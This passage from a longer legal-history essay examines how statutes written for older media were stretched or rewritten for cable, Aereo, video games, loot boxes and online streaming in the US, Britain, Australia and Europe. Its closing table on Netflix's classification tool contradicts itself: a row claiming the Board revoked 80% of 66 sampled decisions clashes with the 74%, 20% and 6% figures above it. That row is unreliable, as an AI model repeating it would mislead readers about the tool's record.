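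By the time the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Teleprompter Corp. v. Columbia Broadcasting System, Inc.* (1974), cable companies were less like neighbours sharing an aerial. One system in the case carried a station from more than 450 miles away. According to a brief, the system at Farmington, New Mexico, imported a Los Angeles station although 113 others were as near or nearer. The appeals court had held that a cable company performs a work when it imports a signal that no local antenna could receive. The Supreme Court rejected this by six votes to three, reasoning that distance did not change the company's function and that the company did not select anything further once it had chosen its stations.

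The copyright owners argued that imports ruined the market for repeats, since a film already shown by cable was worth less to a local station. The Court answered that advertisers pay for audiences, so stations with more distant viewers could charge more and pay more for films. This is unconvincing because a Los Angeles car dealer has no use for viewers in Farmington, and the appeals court had noted that there was no evidence local advertisers would pay for them. The majority conceded that there were no findings on the point and treated it as irrelevant to what "perform" meant. In 1975 the Supreme Court extended this reading beyond cable, relying on both decisions to hold that the owner of a food shop did not perform the songs that customers heard on his radio.

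Congress overturned the two cable decisions in the Copyright Act of 1976 by removing Stewart's line between broadcasters, who perform, and viewers, who do not. Under the new definition, to perform a film or television programme is to show its images or make its sounds audible, so even a person who switches on a set at home performs. This does not infringe copyright because the owner's right covers only performing "publicly". Under a new Transmit Clause, sending a performance to the public by any "device or process" is itself a public performance, whether people receive it together or separately, at the same time or at different times. Section 111 gave cable systems a compulsory licence to retransmit broadcasts without the owners' permission, provided they paid fees and met statutory conditions.

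### Aereo's antennas

Aereo, a company that opened in New York in 2012, let subscribers watch broadcast television over the internet. Its warehouse held thousands of dime-sized antennas. When a subscriber chose a programme, a server assigned one antenna to that person alone and tuned it. The system converted the signal into data, saved a copy in the subscriber's own folder, and began streaming from that copy a few seconds later. Subscribers who watched the same programme each used a separate antenna and a separate copy.

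Aereo chose this design more for legal reasons than for engineering ones. In 2008 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, had ruled on a cable company's remote video recorder, which kept a separate copy for each customer. It held that playing a copy back to that customer was not a transmission to the public. Aereo applied the same reasoning to nearly live television. The trial court refused to stop the service in 2012, and the Second Circuit also sided with Aereo in 2013. Judge Denny Chin, dissenting, called the system a "Rube Goldberg-like contrivance", after the cartoonist who drew absurdly complicated machines for simple tasks.

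In *American Broadcasting Cos. v. Aereo*, the Supreme Court reversed a ruling for Aereo by six votes to three in June 2014. Aereo argued that it only supplied equipment and that its subscribers did the performing. Justice Breyer found the Copyright Act's definition of "perform" unclear, so he turned to its history. Congress had rewritten the Act to reach companies that picked up broadcasts and carried them to paying customers, and Aereo did the same. He accepted one difference, that a 1960s cable system sent every channel all the time while Aereo's equipment did nothing until a subscriber clicked. But he reasoned that cable customers had also chosen a channel, by turning a knob, and that neither subscribers nor broadcasters could see the difference.

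He treated the separate transmissions similarly, reasoning that a person who emails the same message to ten friends individually has still communicated it to all of them. If individual antennas made a service private, he argued, cable companies could install them too and stop paying for copyright. The ruling did not cover people who receive works they already own, and he left online storage and remote recorders for later cases.

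Justice Scalia's dissent relied on a rule that appeals courts had used for automated services, under which a company infringes directly only if it does something deliberate to the copyrighted work, usually choosing it. The owner of a copy shop is not directly liable for what customers photocopy, but a video-on-demand service is directly liable for the films it offers because it selects them. Scalia compared Aereo to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card. He also thought Aereo differed from the old cable systems, which by 1974 were choosing distant stations and selling advertisements.

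Scalia's main objection was that the majority gave no test for what counts as resembling cable television. If the test was whether a service offered live television, Aereo could avoid it by making subscribers wait until each programme had finished. If the test was whether a service captured broadcasts at a user's request, it would also cover remote recorders, whose legality the majority said it was not deciding. Scalia agreed that Aereo's service probably should not be allowed, but noted that the broadcasters had other claims pending, including one for copying, and thought closing any remaining loophole was up to Congress.

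Breyer's argument about Aereo itself is the stronger one. Any cable company could have bought smaller antennas to claim the same exemption, which would have undone much of the 1976 Act. Scalia's complaint that the ruling lacked a test proved fair almost immediately, when Aereo changed its position and argued that if it resembled a cable system, it should have a cable system's compulsory licence. The US Copyright Office replied in July 2014 that it believed the licence did not cover retransmission over the internet. In October Alison Nathan, a federal judge in Manhattan, held that Aereo did not become a cable system by performing works as one does, and ordered it to stop its nearly live service. The company filed for bankruptcy in November.

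Nathan's reasoning is sound as a reading of the statute's text. "Perform" covers anyone who shows a work, while the licence has its own definition of a cable system. But the Supreme Court had based Aereo's liability on what Congress wanted for cable companies in 1976, which was for them to pay a set fee and keep operating. Aereo was denied the licence that would have let it do the same.

### Building a service around a definition

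Aereo's engineering protected it while judges asked how the system worked, but stopped protecting it once they asked what the service was. It may even have hurt Aereo's case, since a warehouse full of antennas that customers did not need was good evidence that the design was meant to avoid copyright liability. The Supreme Court could apply the existing statute to Aereo, whereas the US Commerce Department needed a new rule to catch Nvidia's altered chips, because a judge cannot extend a numerical limit by comparing one product with another. After the Aereo decision, however, other designers of online services could no longer tell from the statute or the 2008 ruling whether separate copies would protect them.

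Early cable companies put antennas on hills because the terrain blocked broadcast signals, not to avoid copyright law, which happened not to cover them. Even so, the gap in the law affected what they built afterwards. While the legal meaning of "perform" excluded cable relays, a company importing a distant station paid for the relay but not for the programmes, and the relays multiplied.

### The dates

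| Service and text | Adopted | First clear misfit | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast television: US Communications Act | June 1934 | None | Not needed |
| Broadcast television: "other like services" in Australia's constitution | 1900 | None; the High Court confirmed the fit in 1965 | Not needed |
| Cable regulation: US Communications Act | June 1934 | 1959: the FCC finds that cable is in neither category | 1968 in part, by the Supreme Court; 1984, by Congress |
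| Cable copyright: US Copyright Act | March 1909 | June 1968: *Fortnightly* | October 1976, by Congress |

In cable regulation, the misfit appeared after 25 years, in 1959, and took another 25 to repair. Counting the 1968 judgment as the repair would cut the second figure to nine years, but that judgment supported only rules connected to broadcasting, and in 1979 the Supreme Court struck down the FCC's rules on public channels. In copyright, the misfit appeared after 59 years and took eight to repair. The figure of 59 years arguably overstates how long the 1909 wording fit, since cable systems had been retransmitting films for well over a decade before the Supreme Court ruled, although until then the lower courts had applied the old word "perform" to them. The 1976 text lasted 36 years before a judge refused to apply it to Aereo in 2012, and the Supreme Court reversed that result in 2014.

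## Video games under film and video law

In the 1980s and 1990s, several countries regulated video games under laws written for films and videos, which in Britain had developed from a fire safety statute.

### Fire safety and film censorship

Early film burned easily, and many projectors lit it by heating a lump of lime with a gas flame. In 1897 a fire at a charity bazaar in Paris killed perhaps 140 people and alerted the British public to the danger of film shows. Councils had few powers to respond. Williams (1997) explains in *The Cinematograph Act of 1909* that they relied on a 1751 law about disorderly houses. One London official complained that this law required a hall to have a licence if a pianist accompanied the films, but not if a mechanical piano did.

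Herbert Samuel, a Home Office minister, brought a bill on film shows to the Commons on 21 April 1909 and asked members to pass it in the few minutes available. Hansard records that he spoke only about fires. Another MP, Watson Rutherford, asked why Parliament was singling out film shows when magic lanterns were almost as dangerous, and why county councils should hold the licensing power. The bill passed later that year as the Cinematograph Act, which let councils license premises "on such terms and conditions" as they decided.

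The Act came into force in January 1910, and in February the London County Council used it to close cinemas on Sundays. A court upheld the Sunday closing in *London County Council v Bermondsey Bioscope Co* (1911). The Kinematograph Year Book (1944), a trade annual, noted that courts had upheld Sunday closing even for cinemas showing non-flammable film. Councils then began to forbid indecent films. The film industry wanted one standard for the whole country, and in 1912 it set up the British Board of Film Censors, now the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC). The BBFC's own history lists 43 grounds on which its first examiners cut films, including "references to controversial politics" and "relations of capital and labour".

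The Act gave the licensing power to councils, so it was unclear whether a council could leave the decision to a private board. In 1921 a court said it could not. In *Mills v London County Council* (decided in 1924, reported in 1925), another court accepted an arrangement in which the council kept the final say. This was still the position when Lord Denning reviewed the history in the Court of Appeal in *Regina v. Greater London Council, Ex parte Blackburn and Another* (1976). He said the board had "no existence known to the law", yet in practice it did the censoring. In 1975 it viewed 417 feature films and passed 400.

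Judges disagreed for decades about how far the conditions could go. In 1915 a court struck down a rule keeping young children out of cinemas after 9 p.m., holding that a concern for children's health had no connection with the use of the premises. In *Associated Provincial Picture Houses, Limited v Wednesbury Corporation* (1947), Lord Greene said in the Court of Appeal that the 1915 majority had read the licensing power much too narrowly. In 1952 Parliament required councils to keep children out of unsuitable films and let them rely on another body's ratings. By then cinemas had almost stopped using inflammable film, and Williams points out that Parliament also changed the Act's stated purpose from "securing safety" to "regulating".

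Williams calls the control of content an unintended result of the law. Parliament did not intend it, but perhaps some of the law's supporters did. Walter Reynolds, the London council's expert on film safety, had campaigned for the law. In February 1909, he told a trade paper that the council would be able to refuse renewals to places that put on "undesirable shows".

### Video cassettes

A council's licence covered the premises where people watched a film, so it did not apply to a cassette that someone played at home. The nearest available law was the Obscene Publications Act 1959, which made it a crime to publish material that tended to "deprave and corrupt" its likely audience. Parliament had left cinema films out of that Act because the censors already dealt with them. For other recordings, publishing included showing, playing or projecting them.

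In *Attorney General's Reference (No 5 of 1980)* (1980), the defendants argued that this meant conventional celluloid film, since a video system does not project light onto a screen. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Justice Lawton said that the electrical impulses on the tape "are thrown onto the television screen", which in ordinary speech is projection. He accepted that courts should be slow to apply old words to equipment that Parliament probably had not contemplated, but thought they could do so if the words were wide enough. Mr Justice Stephen had reasoned in the same way about the telephone a century earlier. Lawton's reading of "project" is strained, but he hardly needed it, because the Act also covers playing, and people play cassettes.

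In June 1982 a minister told the Commons that the 1959 Act covered cassettes like any other published article, according to Hansard. But obscenity prosecutions came after publication, and the law set no age limits. A press campaign against "video nasties", meaning violent horror films on cassette, led to a private member's bill from the MP Graham Bright. The resulting *Video Recordings Act 1984* extended the cinema's age ratings to the home and made it an offence to supply a recording that the BBFC had not classified, unless it was exempt. It defined a "video work" as a series of images produced electronically from a disc or magnetic tape and shown as a moving picture.

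### The exemption for games

On 16 March 1984, Bright told the Commons about a newspaper campaign to stop Harrods selling a video game that included scenes of killing and raping a girl. His late amendments added video games to the bill but exempted most of them. According to Hansard, Matthew Parris warned in the debate that new technology might not fit the words "disc or magnetic tape". The warning was sound, because a game cartridge stores its data on a chip. Parliament later added "any other device capable of storing data electronically".

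The exemption covered three kinds of work: those designed to inform or educate, those concerned with sport, religion or music, and video games. A game lost the exemption if, to any significant extent, it showed content listed in the Act, such as human sexual activity or "gross violence towards, humans or animals". In 1995 Parliament added techniques useful for committing crimes to the list. The Act did not say who should decide whether a game was exempt.

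In practice, publishers decided whether to submit a game for classification. After an outcry in 1993 over *Night Trap*, a game about girls in danger, the industry set up voluntary ratings under the Video Standards Council. Publishers usually sent a game there first, and passed it to the BBFC if the Council rated it 18. Green (1997) pointed out in *Banned*, an article in The Independent, that they did not have to. Selling an unclassified game that needed a certificate could mean two years in prison, but nobody had ever been prosecuted for it.

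*Carmageddon*, a driving game in which players could run over pedestrians and cows, tested the exemption in 1997. Its publisher, SCI, announced it with a press release headed "Murder in the Streets". SCI then submitted the game to the BBFC, although lawyers had said that it did not need classifying. The BBFC refused a certificate in May because "the pleasures on offer were those of killing for kicks". SCI replaced the pedestrians with zombies and gave the game a voluntary 15 rating. It released the game on 20 June without waiting for the BBFC, and the game went to number one in the charts.

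The zombie version raised the same concern about killing for kicks, but zombies were arguably neither humans nor animals. The Act listed the kinds of image that made a video harmful, and a game publisher could change the images without changing what the player did. The BBFC says that in the 1990s it was also impossible for examiners to see everything that might happen in a game. SCI later won its appeal over the original version, on condition that the game had a parental lock.

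### *Manhunt 2* and the meaning of harm

In 2007 Rockstar submitted *Manhunt 2*, whose hero escapes from a mental institution and kills his pursuers with weapons including syringes, pliers and power saws. The BBFC rejected it in June. According to its account of the case, *Manhunt 2*, examiners objected to the game's "unremitting bleakness and callousness of tone" and to the lack of anything else for the player to enjoy. They had passed the first *Manhunt* uncut in 2003 but considered it at the very top of what an 18 certificate allowed. Rockstar submitted a toned-down version, which the BBFC rejected in October.

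Rockstar appealed to the Video Appeals Committee, set up under the 1984 Act, and won by four votes to three in December. The case concerned a 1994 amendment, passed after the murder of the toddler James Bulger, that required the BBFC to consider the harm a video might do. The committee had looked for actual harm and had also relied on a minister's remark that some works might have a "devastating effect" on people or society.

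The BBFC took the committee to the High Court, and Mr Justice Mitting quashed the decision on 24 January 2008. 5RB's *R (on the application of British Board of Film Classification)* (2008), a summary by a barristers' chambers, reports his reasoning that the minister had offered an example, not a test, and that because the Act referred to harm "that may be" caused, the BBFC did not need to prove that harm had happened. This is plainly what the words mean, and nobody could show actual harm from a game not yet on sale. The committee reconsidered the revised game in March under the correct test but again allowed the appeal by four votes to three. The BBFC issued an 18 certificate, and the original version remains banned.

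### PEGI and the lapse of the 1984 Act

In September 2007 the Prime Minister asked the psychologist Tanya Byron to review the risks that the internet and video games posed to children. She reported in March 2008 that the rating system was confusing. All games carried voluntary ratings from Pan European Game Information (PEGI), the industry's European scheme, and some also carried BBFC certificates, which were legally enforceable. Byron proposed making ratings legally enforceable for every game rated 12 or above, with the BBFC rating those games and PEGI the rest.

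The government consulted on Byron's proposal and three alternatives. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport chose PEGI alone in its *Government Response to a Consultation* (2009). The regulators had each argued for their own scheme. The publishers' trade body, ELSPA, praised PEGI because it was not "a film rating regime which tries to adapt itself to interactive media". Supporters of the BBFC replied that parents already understood its symbols from cinemas and DVDs. The government chose PEGI mainly for its reach. It argued that if a game had different ratings in Britain and the rest of Europe, an adult playing an 18-rated game elsewhere in Europe might unknowingly face a 12-year-old in Britain. That argument is weak because a rating on a box does not check anyone's age. The better argument was that small developers selling games online could not afford a separate rating in every country.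 Out-Law reported that Byron herself backed the single system.

While officials were preparing the new law in August 2009, they discovered that the old one had never been enforceable. A European directive required member states to send draft technical rules to the European Commission so that other countries could comment before the rules became law, and Britain had not done this with the 1984 Act. The government sent the text to Brussels on 10 September and waited the required three months. In January 2010, Parliament repealed the Act's provisions and immediately brought them back into force. The discovery did little for people who had already been convicted. Local Government Lawyer's *Appeal court rejects application to quash convictions* reports a case in which the defendants had possessed more than 15,000 unclassified recordings and the court let their convictions stand.

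The repair restored a law that was out of date in other ways. In the debate on reviving it, the Conservative MP John Whittingdale recalled in *Video recording Bill* that in 1983 Bright had described a video recording as "a physical product". Whittingdale had found two films that the BBFC had banned in 2008 freely available on file-sharing sites. He supported the bill but compared it to bolting the front door with the back door wide open. He also mentioned that *The Evil Dead*, once on the list of banned videos, had recently been given away with The Sun, the newspaper behind the Harrods campaign.

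The *Digital Economy Act 2010* then separated games from other videos and rewrote their exemption. A game now also loses the exemption if it shows realistic violence towards characters who are neither human nor animal, which would include zombies. Since the change took effect on 30 July 2012, the Video Standards Council has rated games under the PEGI system, and a shop that sells a 12-rated game to a younger child commits an offence. The Council can also refuse to rate a game, which keeps it out of shops. But the law still applies only to copies on physical storage, so it does not cover downloaded games or streamed films.

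The 2010 Act also let ministers use regulations, rather than a new statute, to amend the list of content that ends an exemption. They used the power in 2014 to narrow the exemption for music and sports videos, which Whittingdale had called a loophole.

### Australia's missing category

Australia's federal classification Act of 1995 set up a national scheme for films, publications and computer games, but the scheme had no adult rating for games. A film could be rated R18+, which restricted it to adults. The highest rating for a game was MA15+, for players of 15 and over, because ministers feared that interactive violence would affect children more than violence on film. The Classification Board had to refuse any game with stronger content, and shops could not sell refused games.

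Publishers mostly responded to refusals by editing their games. After the board refused *Grand Theft Auto III* in December 2001, its publisher removed some sexual content and received an MA15+ rating. In 2008 the board refused *Fallout 3* because players could use morphine to ignore injuries, and the developer renamed the drug Med-X in every country's version. In other cases the board put violent games in the MA15+ category. Australians could legally play *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* at 15, although the BBFC had restricted it to adults. The lack of an adult category kept some games from adults and let younger teenagers have others.

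The federal, state and territory ministers responsible for classification had to agree unanimously to any change. South Australia's attorney-general, Michael Atkinson, refused for years, arguing that children would get hold of adult games whatever the label said. A public consultation in 2009 and 2010 drew more than 58,000 submissions, almost all in favour of an adult rating. Atkinson left the post in 2010, ministers agreed in 2011, and the R18+ rating for games began on 1 January 2013. The board still refused to classify some games, including *Saints Row IV* that June.

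### Violence and obscenity in the United States

American games have carried voluntary ratings since 1994. In 2005 California tried to go further with a law that banned the sale or rental of violent games to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $1,000. It covered games in which a player could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault the image of a human being. The rest of the definition came from obscenity law. The game also had to appeal to a "deviant or morbid interest of minors", offend community standards of what suited them and have no serious value for them. The Supreme Court had allowed a similar rule for sexual material in 1968, when it upheld the conviction of a New York shopkeeper who had sold "girlie" magazines to a 16-year-old.

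In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's law by seven votes to two. Justice Scalia, writing for five justices, held that games are speech, like books and films, and that obscenity covers only sexual material. California could not create a new category of unprotected speech by copying the wording of an old one. He wrote that American law had no tradition of shielding children from violent stories, citing *Hansel and Gretel*, in which the children kill the witch. He also thought interactivity was not new, because children had been choosing the endings of adventure books since 1969.

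California therefore needed very strong evidence, and Scalia found its evidence weak. The studies it relied on showed a correlation between violent games and aggression but did not show that the games caused it. Their main author had found effects of about the same size from watching cartoons. If California wanted to prevent those effects, a law that covered only games was far too narrow.

Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts, agreed that the law was invalid, but only because it was too vague. He argued that communities had shared ideas about sexual material for children, but none about violence. He warned the majority against assuming that games were just another medium, because players might soon act out killings in worlds they could hardly tell from reality. Justice Thomas, dissenting, argued that the founding generation would not have recognised a right to speak to children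 without going through their parents. Justice Breyer, also dissenting, gave the evidence more weight, cited dozens of studies, and said that judges should defer to legislators on a disputed scientific question. He also found it odd that a state could stop a 13-year-old buying a magazine with a picture of a nude woman, but not a game in which the player ties up, tortures and kills a woman.

Breyer's example is a good criticism of American law but not a good reason to uphold California's statute, because the oddity comes from treating sex and violence differently, which applies to novels and films as much as to games. Scalia's reasoning is less complete on interactivity. An adventure book gives its reader a few choices, while a game can reward a player for repeating an act hundreds of times, which troubled the BBFC's examiners in *Manhunt 2*.

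### Loot boxes

A loot box is a package of random items in a game, such as costumes, weapons or footballers. Players can often buy one with real money without knowing what they will get. Legislators had written gambling laws for casinos and lotteries, and officials reached opposite conclusions about whether those laws covered loot boxes, depending largely on how each law defined a prize.

Belgium's 1999 gambling law defines gambling as a game with a stake, an element of chance and a win or loss, and the win can be of any kind. In April 2018 the Belgian Gaming Commission concluded that paid loot boxes in *FIFA 18*, *Overwatch* and *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* were illegal gambling. Electronic Arts, which publishes *FIFA*, stopped selling Belgian players the points they used to buy loot boxes. But in 2022 the legal researcher Leon Xiao checked the 100 highest-earning iPhone games in Belgium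 and found paid loot boxes in 82.

In 2019, the Dutch gambling regulator imposed penalties of up to €10 million on Electronic Arts over *FIFA*. A lower court agreed, but on 9 March 2022 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, annulled the penalties. It held that opening a pack of players was not a game in its own right, because most people obtained and used the packs as part of a football game that depended mainly on skill. Buying packs without ever playing a match would be very like buying lottery tickets, so the result depended on what the judges counted as the game, much as the Australian radio case depended on what counted as a telephone.

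Britain's Gambling Act 2005 defines a prize as money or something worth money. The Gambling Commission said in 2017 that most loot boxes fell outside the Act, because players could not officially cash in what they won. A House of Lords committee urged ministers in 2020 to bring loot boxes under the Act at once. The government decided in July 2022 not to amend the Act. It accepted that people with gambling problems tended to spend more on loot boxes, but said the research had not established why, and that a wider definition might cover things nobody meant to regulate. It asked the industry to stop children buying loot boxes without a parent's approval, and publishers issued principles in 2023.

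Australia used its classification scheme instead. Since 22 September 2024, new games with paid loot boxes must be rated at least M, which recommends them for players aged 15 and over but does not stop younger children from buying them. Games that simulate gambling, such as slot machines played for pretend money, must be rated R18+. Under this approach, regulators don't have to decide whether a loot box is legally a bet, but the rule is weaker.

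In 2026 the same loot box can still be illegal gambling in Belgium, a reason for a higher age rating in Australia and a matter for an industry code in Britain. Dutch ministers have said they want a European ban. Brazil has acted most directly, with a law that has prohibited loot boxes in games aimed at children and teenagers since March 2026.

### The dates

| Technology and text | Adopted | First clear misfit | Repaired |
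|---|---|---|---|
| Film content: Cinematograph Act | 1909 | 1910: London uses fire licences to close cinemas on Sundays | 1952, by Parliament |
| Video cassettes: Obscene Publications Act | 1959 | 1980: doubt whether playing a cassette is publishing | 1980, by the Court of Appeal |
| British games: Video Recordings Act | 1984 | June 1997: *Carmageddon* with zombies | July 2012, under an Act of 2010 |
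| Australian games: classification scheme | 1995 | December 2001: *Grand Theft Auto III* refused | January 2013, by the federal parliament and the states |
| Loot boxes: British Gambling Act | 2005 | 2017: the regulator says most are outside the Act | Not repaired by 2026 |

The British exemption for games stopped fitting after 13 years and took another 15 to repair. The Australian scheme stopped fitting after six years and took another 11 to repair. The film Act stopped fitting after one year, the shortest time so far, because councils wanted to use it for something else as soon as they had it. The slow repair did not hurt the councils, since courts kept upholding their conditions. The date for loot boxes is the most open to dispute, because anyone who thinks a prize must be worth money would say that the Gambling Act fits loot boxes correctly and needs no repair.

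## Streaming under broadcasting law

Britain's age-rating law covers only physical copies, and older television laws also fit poorly once programmes moved to the internet. Their drafters had in mind a small number of stations, each of which occupied a frequency or cable channel, showed programmes at fixed times and had premises in the country that licensed it. A streaming service may have none of these features. Viewers choose what to watch and when, so there is no schedule. The service uses no frequency, so the state has no scarce resource to allocate. It can also serve a country from abroad, and may be run by one person with a webcam.

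Legislators and judges therefore had to decide which features of a television station the law was meant to regulate, and the European Union has changed its answer twice.

### Europe's moving definition of television

In 1989 the EU's predecessor adopted common rules for television so that a channel lawful in one member state could broadcast to all of them. The rules required broadcasters to reserve most of their transmission time for European works. They defined television broadcasting as the initial transmission, by wire or over the air, of programmes "intended for reception by the public". The definition excluded services that supplied information on individual demand.

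A Dutch company, Mediakabel, tested that exclusion with Filmtime, a service that offered subscribers 60 films a month. A subscriber ordered and paid for a film, then received a key that unscrambled it at one of the times Mediakabel had set. The Dutch media regulator said that Filmtime was television and needed its authorisation. Mediakabel replied that the service was a form of electronic commerce because each customer asked for a particular film.

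In *Mediakabel BV v Commissariaat voor de Media* (2005), the European Court of Justice sided with the regulator, holding that television means sending the same images simultaneously to an indeterminate number of potential viewers. Filmtime, Mediakabel's pay-per-view film service, met this definition because its signal reached every subscriber at once, even though only those with a key could watch. The court considered it irrelevant that Filmtime competed with other kinds of service, since the law need not treat services with different characteristics alike. Mediakabel also argued that it could not meet a quota for European films when customers decided what to watch. The court answered that the quota applied to what a company transmitted, which Mediakabel chose.

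This test was easy to apply, but it made the law depend on who set the starting time. A film that a broadcaster scheduled for eight o'clock was television, but the same film was electronic commerce if the customer chose when to start it. Services were moving steadily towards on-demand viewing.

EU legislators responded in December 2007 with a directive that they re-enacted in 2010 as the Audiovisual Media Services Directive. It also covered on-demand services, but under lighter rules because their viewers have more choice and control. The directive applied to a service if a provider had editorial responsibility for it and its principal purpose was to offer the general public programmes comparable in form and content to television. According to the preamble, on-demand services are "television-like" because they compete for the same audience, so the legislators based the law on the competition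 that the court had dismissed in 2005. The preamble also excluded online newspapers, and websites where private users shared videos without competing with television.

Newspapers soon began to publish video. In 2011 the British regulator, Ofcom, upheld an appeal by *The Sun* against the regulation of its online videos. Austria's regulator reached the opposite conclusion in 2012 about the *Tiroler Tageszeitung*, whose website had a separate page with more than 300 clips, from 30 seconds to several minutes long. The clips covered local news, sport, film trailers and crafts for children, and very few related to the paper's articles. The regulator decided that the page was an on-demand service that the publisher, New Media Online, should have reported.

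The News Media Association's *AVMSD and Online Regulation Briefing* (2022), a guide for British publishers, reprints the EU court's judgment of October 2015. New Media Online, which ran a newspaper's website, had argued that its clips were not comparable to television in form and content. The Austrian court doubted that they were, since traditional television had never offered such a collection of short videos. The EU court said that each clip should be compared with television, which also has short programmes. It then held that the principal purpose of a service depends on the service itself, whatever else its owner does. Otherwise a company could escape the rules by attaching its videos to a larger website. The Austrian court had to determine whether the video page stood on its own or was inseparable from the newspaper's journalism, and a separate web address was not enough to settle this.

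The judgment blocked one way of designing around the definition but opened another, which the News Media Association suggested to newspapers. They could embed videos in articles and link the two closely, so that readers would not watch the clips independently. This was fair advice under the court's test, but it meant that the same clip could fall inside or outside television law depending on the text around it.

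In 2014 Peugeot put a 15-second film about a sports car on its YouTube channel without the fuel consumption and emissions figures that German law required in car advertisements. The law exempted audiovisual media services such as television, and Peugeot claimed its channel was one. *Classification of promotional channels on video platforms* (Etteldorf, 2018) reports that the EU court rejected this claim in February 2018 because the channel's principal purpose was not to provide programmes. Any information or entertainment in the videos served only to sell cars. The court was right about the channel's purpose, but the exemption now covered a car advertisement in a television commercial break and not the same advertisement on YouTube.

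In November 2018 the EU revised the directive. The revision dropped the comparison with television, allowed programmes to be of any length, and added video clips to its examples of programmes. It also created a category for video-sharing platforms such as YouTube, which organise the videos that users upload, often with algorithms, but do not choose them. These platforms must take appropriate measures to protect children from harmful videos and the public from incitement to violence or hatred. The legislators based these duties on what the platforms do rather than on how closely they resemble television.

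The directive puts each service mainly under the jurisdiction of the member state where it is established. For Netflix that is the Netherlands, whose regulator was a party to the Mediakabel case. Britain has since left this arrangement, and its Media Act 2024 lets ministers place large streaming services, including foreign ones, under a content code written by Ofcom.

### A licence for PietSmietTV

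EU law sets minimum standards and leaves licensing to the member states. In Germany, the 16 federal states regulate broadcasting through a joint treaty. From 2009 the treaty defined broadcasting as a linear service, one that all viewers receive at the same time. Anyone who offered such a service nationally needed a licence from one of the state media authorities, which decide national cases through a joint commission.

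The commission began to apply this to the internet in earnest in January 2017. *Internet streaming of World Handball Championships required authorisation* (Beckendorf, 2017) reports that the commission found the bank Deutsche Kreditbank should have had a licence to stream 51 matches of the men's handball championship. The commission did not fine the bank but warned that it would be stricter with others.

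On 21 March it turned to PietSmietTV, a channel on the streaming site Twitch that showed video games with commentary by the players, around the clock. The commission told it to apply for a licence by 30 April or face a ban. The Landesanstalt für Medien NRW's *Prüfreport* (2017), published by the authority responsible for the channel, sets out the test in four parts. A service was broadcasting if:

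- it was linear, so that viewers had no influence over when a programme started;
- more than 500 people could watch it at the same time;
- someone had shaped the content editorially;
- it went out regularly and repeatedly, according to a schedule.

PietSmietTV met each part of the definition. Its programme ran continuously, which made it regular, and viewers joined it in progress. The makers selected the games and talked over them. The 500-viewer limit did not exempt the channel, because the limit applied to the number of people who could watch, however few actually did, and Twitch did not cap its audience. Beckendorf's *Twitch.tv channel requires broadcasting licence* (2017) explains that only a stream with a technical limit on viewers could rely on the exemption.

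The same rules exempted most online video from licensing, including videos that viewers started themselves, occasional live streams and unedited footage of an event. The makers of PietSmietTV could therefore put the same recordings on YouTube, for a larger audience, without a licence. The commission had applied the text correctly, but the result was hard to justify. Licensing had made sense when frequencies were scarce and a few owners could dominate public opinion, and neither was a serious worry with people playing video games on Twitch.

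According to Engadget's *Germany wants to regulate a 24-hour livestream as a broadcaster* (2017), the channel's founder, Peter Smits, accepted the decision, and a licence cost between €1,000 and €10,000. Steininger writes in *KEK gibt grünes Licht für Sissorstream* that the makers shut the channel instead of applying. The organisers of a German web-video prize attacked the regulators in an open letter, then met the authority in North Rhine-Westphalia and agreed to work on simpler procedures. Other streamers applied, including Gronkh, one of the country's best-known YouTubers. Steininger's article is about another applicant, Theres Modl, who streamed games several times a week. Her application went to the commission that guards against concentration of media ownership, which had no objection.

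The regulators agreed that the law was out of date. They had said so when they issued the decision, and in March 2018 their chair, Cornelia Holsten, called new legislation unavoidable (die medienanstalten, *Live-Streaming auf Twitch & Co*, 2018) and suggested that streamers might simply notify the authorities. Meanwhile the regulators kept enforcing the old rule, and not only against gamers. In April 2018 they classified three live programmes on the website of *Bild*, Germany's biggest-selling newspaper, as broadcasting. *Bild* had refused to apply for a licence even though one was relatively cheap (Klein, *Regional media authorities classify BILD live streams as broadcasting*, 2018). This case suited the purpose of the law much better, since *Bild* plainly influences public opinion.

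The states replaced the treaty with a new one that took effect on 7 November 2020. It kept licensing but exempted programmes with little significance for the formation of opinion and programmes that average fewer than 20,000 simultaneous users over six months. Land Schleswig-Holstein (2019) explained that the states wanted to make it easier for streamers to distribute their work, and that for the time being they were dropping licences only for these small services. Twitch welcomed the 20,000 threshold. The authorities' 2021 rules count the average number of views per minute over a whole stream, so the limit now depends on actual viewers.

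The threshold of 20,000 viewers is a proxy for influence on opinion. A political commentator with 15,000 viewers needs no licence, while a yearbook by die medienanstalten lists the gaming streamer MontanaBlack among the licensed channels that started in 2021. The authorities evidently do not read the exemption for programmes of little significance as covering all entertainment. According to the yearbook, regulators still approved 104 new national services that year, most of them internet-only. Three companies, including the sports streamer DAZN, obtained approval for 80 streams between them.

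### Rating thousands of titles

Australia's classification Act of 1995 required a rating for any film before its sale or distribution, including by streaming. Television broadcasters could rate their own programmes with trained staff, but streaming services could not. When Netflix opened in Australia in 2015, it sent its original productions to the Classification Board. The Board could not keep up with Netflix, which told a government review that it was adding thousands of hours to its Australian catalogue each month.

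The Act already contained a solution, because Parliament had amended it in September 2014 to let the minister approve classification tools. A tool's decisions count as the Board's own unless the Board revokes them. Games were an early use. Developers answer a questionnaire from the International Age Rating Coalition, and software turns the answers into a rating for each country. Netflix built a program that generated a rating from data about a film's content and added consumer advice, such as a warning about violence. The communications minister, Mitch Fifield (2016), announced a trial of it in December 2016.

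According to Australian Classification's *Report on the Pilot of the Netflix Classification Tool* (2018), officials spent the first eleven months comparing the tool's ratings with those of the Board, and Netflix adjusted the program. They then audited 127 randomly chosen titles. In 96 per cent of cases the tool gave the same rating as the Board, or one level higher where the case was borderline. Once the consumer advice was included, 93 per cent of decisions were "broadly consistent" with the Board's, under a definition agreed between the department and Netflix. Ratings that were too low always failed.

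The minister approved the tool permanently in October 2018. It had made 2,027 decisions that year, and Australian Classification's *Monitoring program for the Netflix Classification Tool 2018–19* (2019) reports what happened when the Board watched 66 of them, chosen at random:

| Result | Titles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same rating as the Board | 49 | 74% |
| One level higher | 13 | 20% |
| One level lower | 4 | 6% |
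| Decision revoked by the Board | 53 | 80% |

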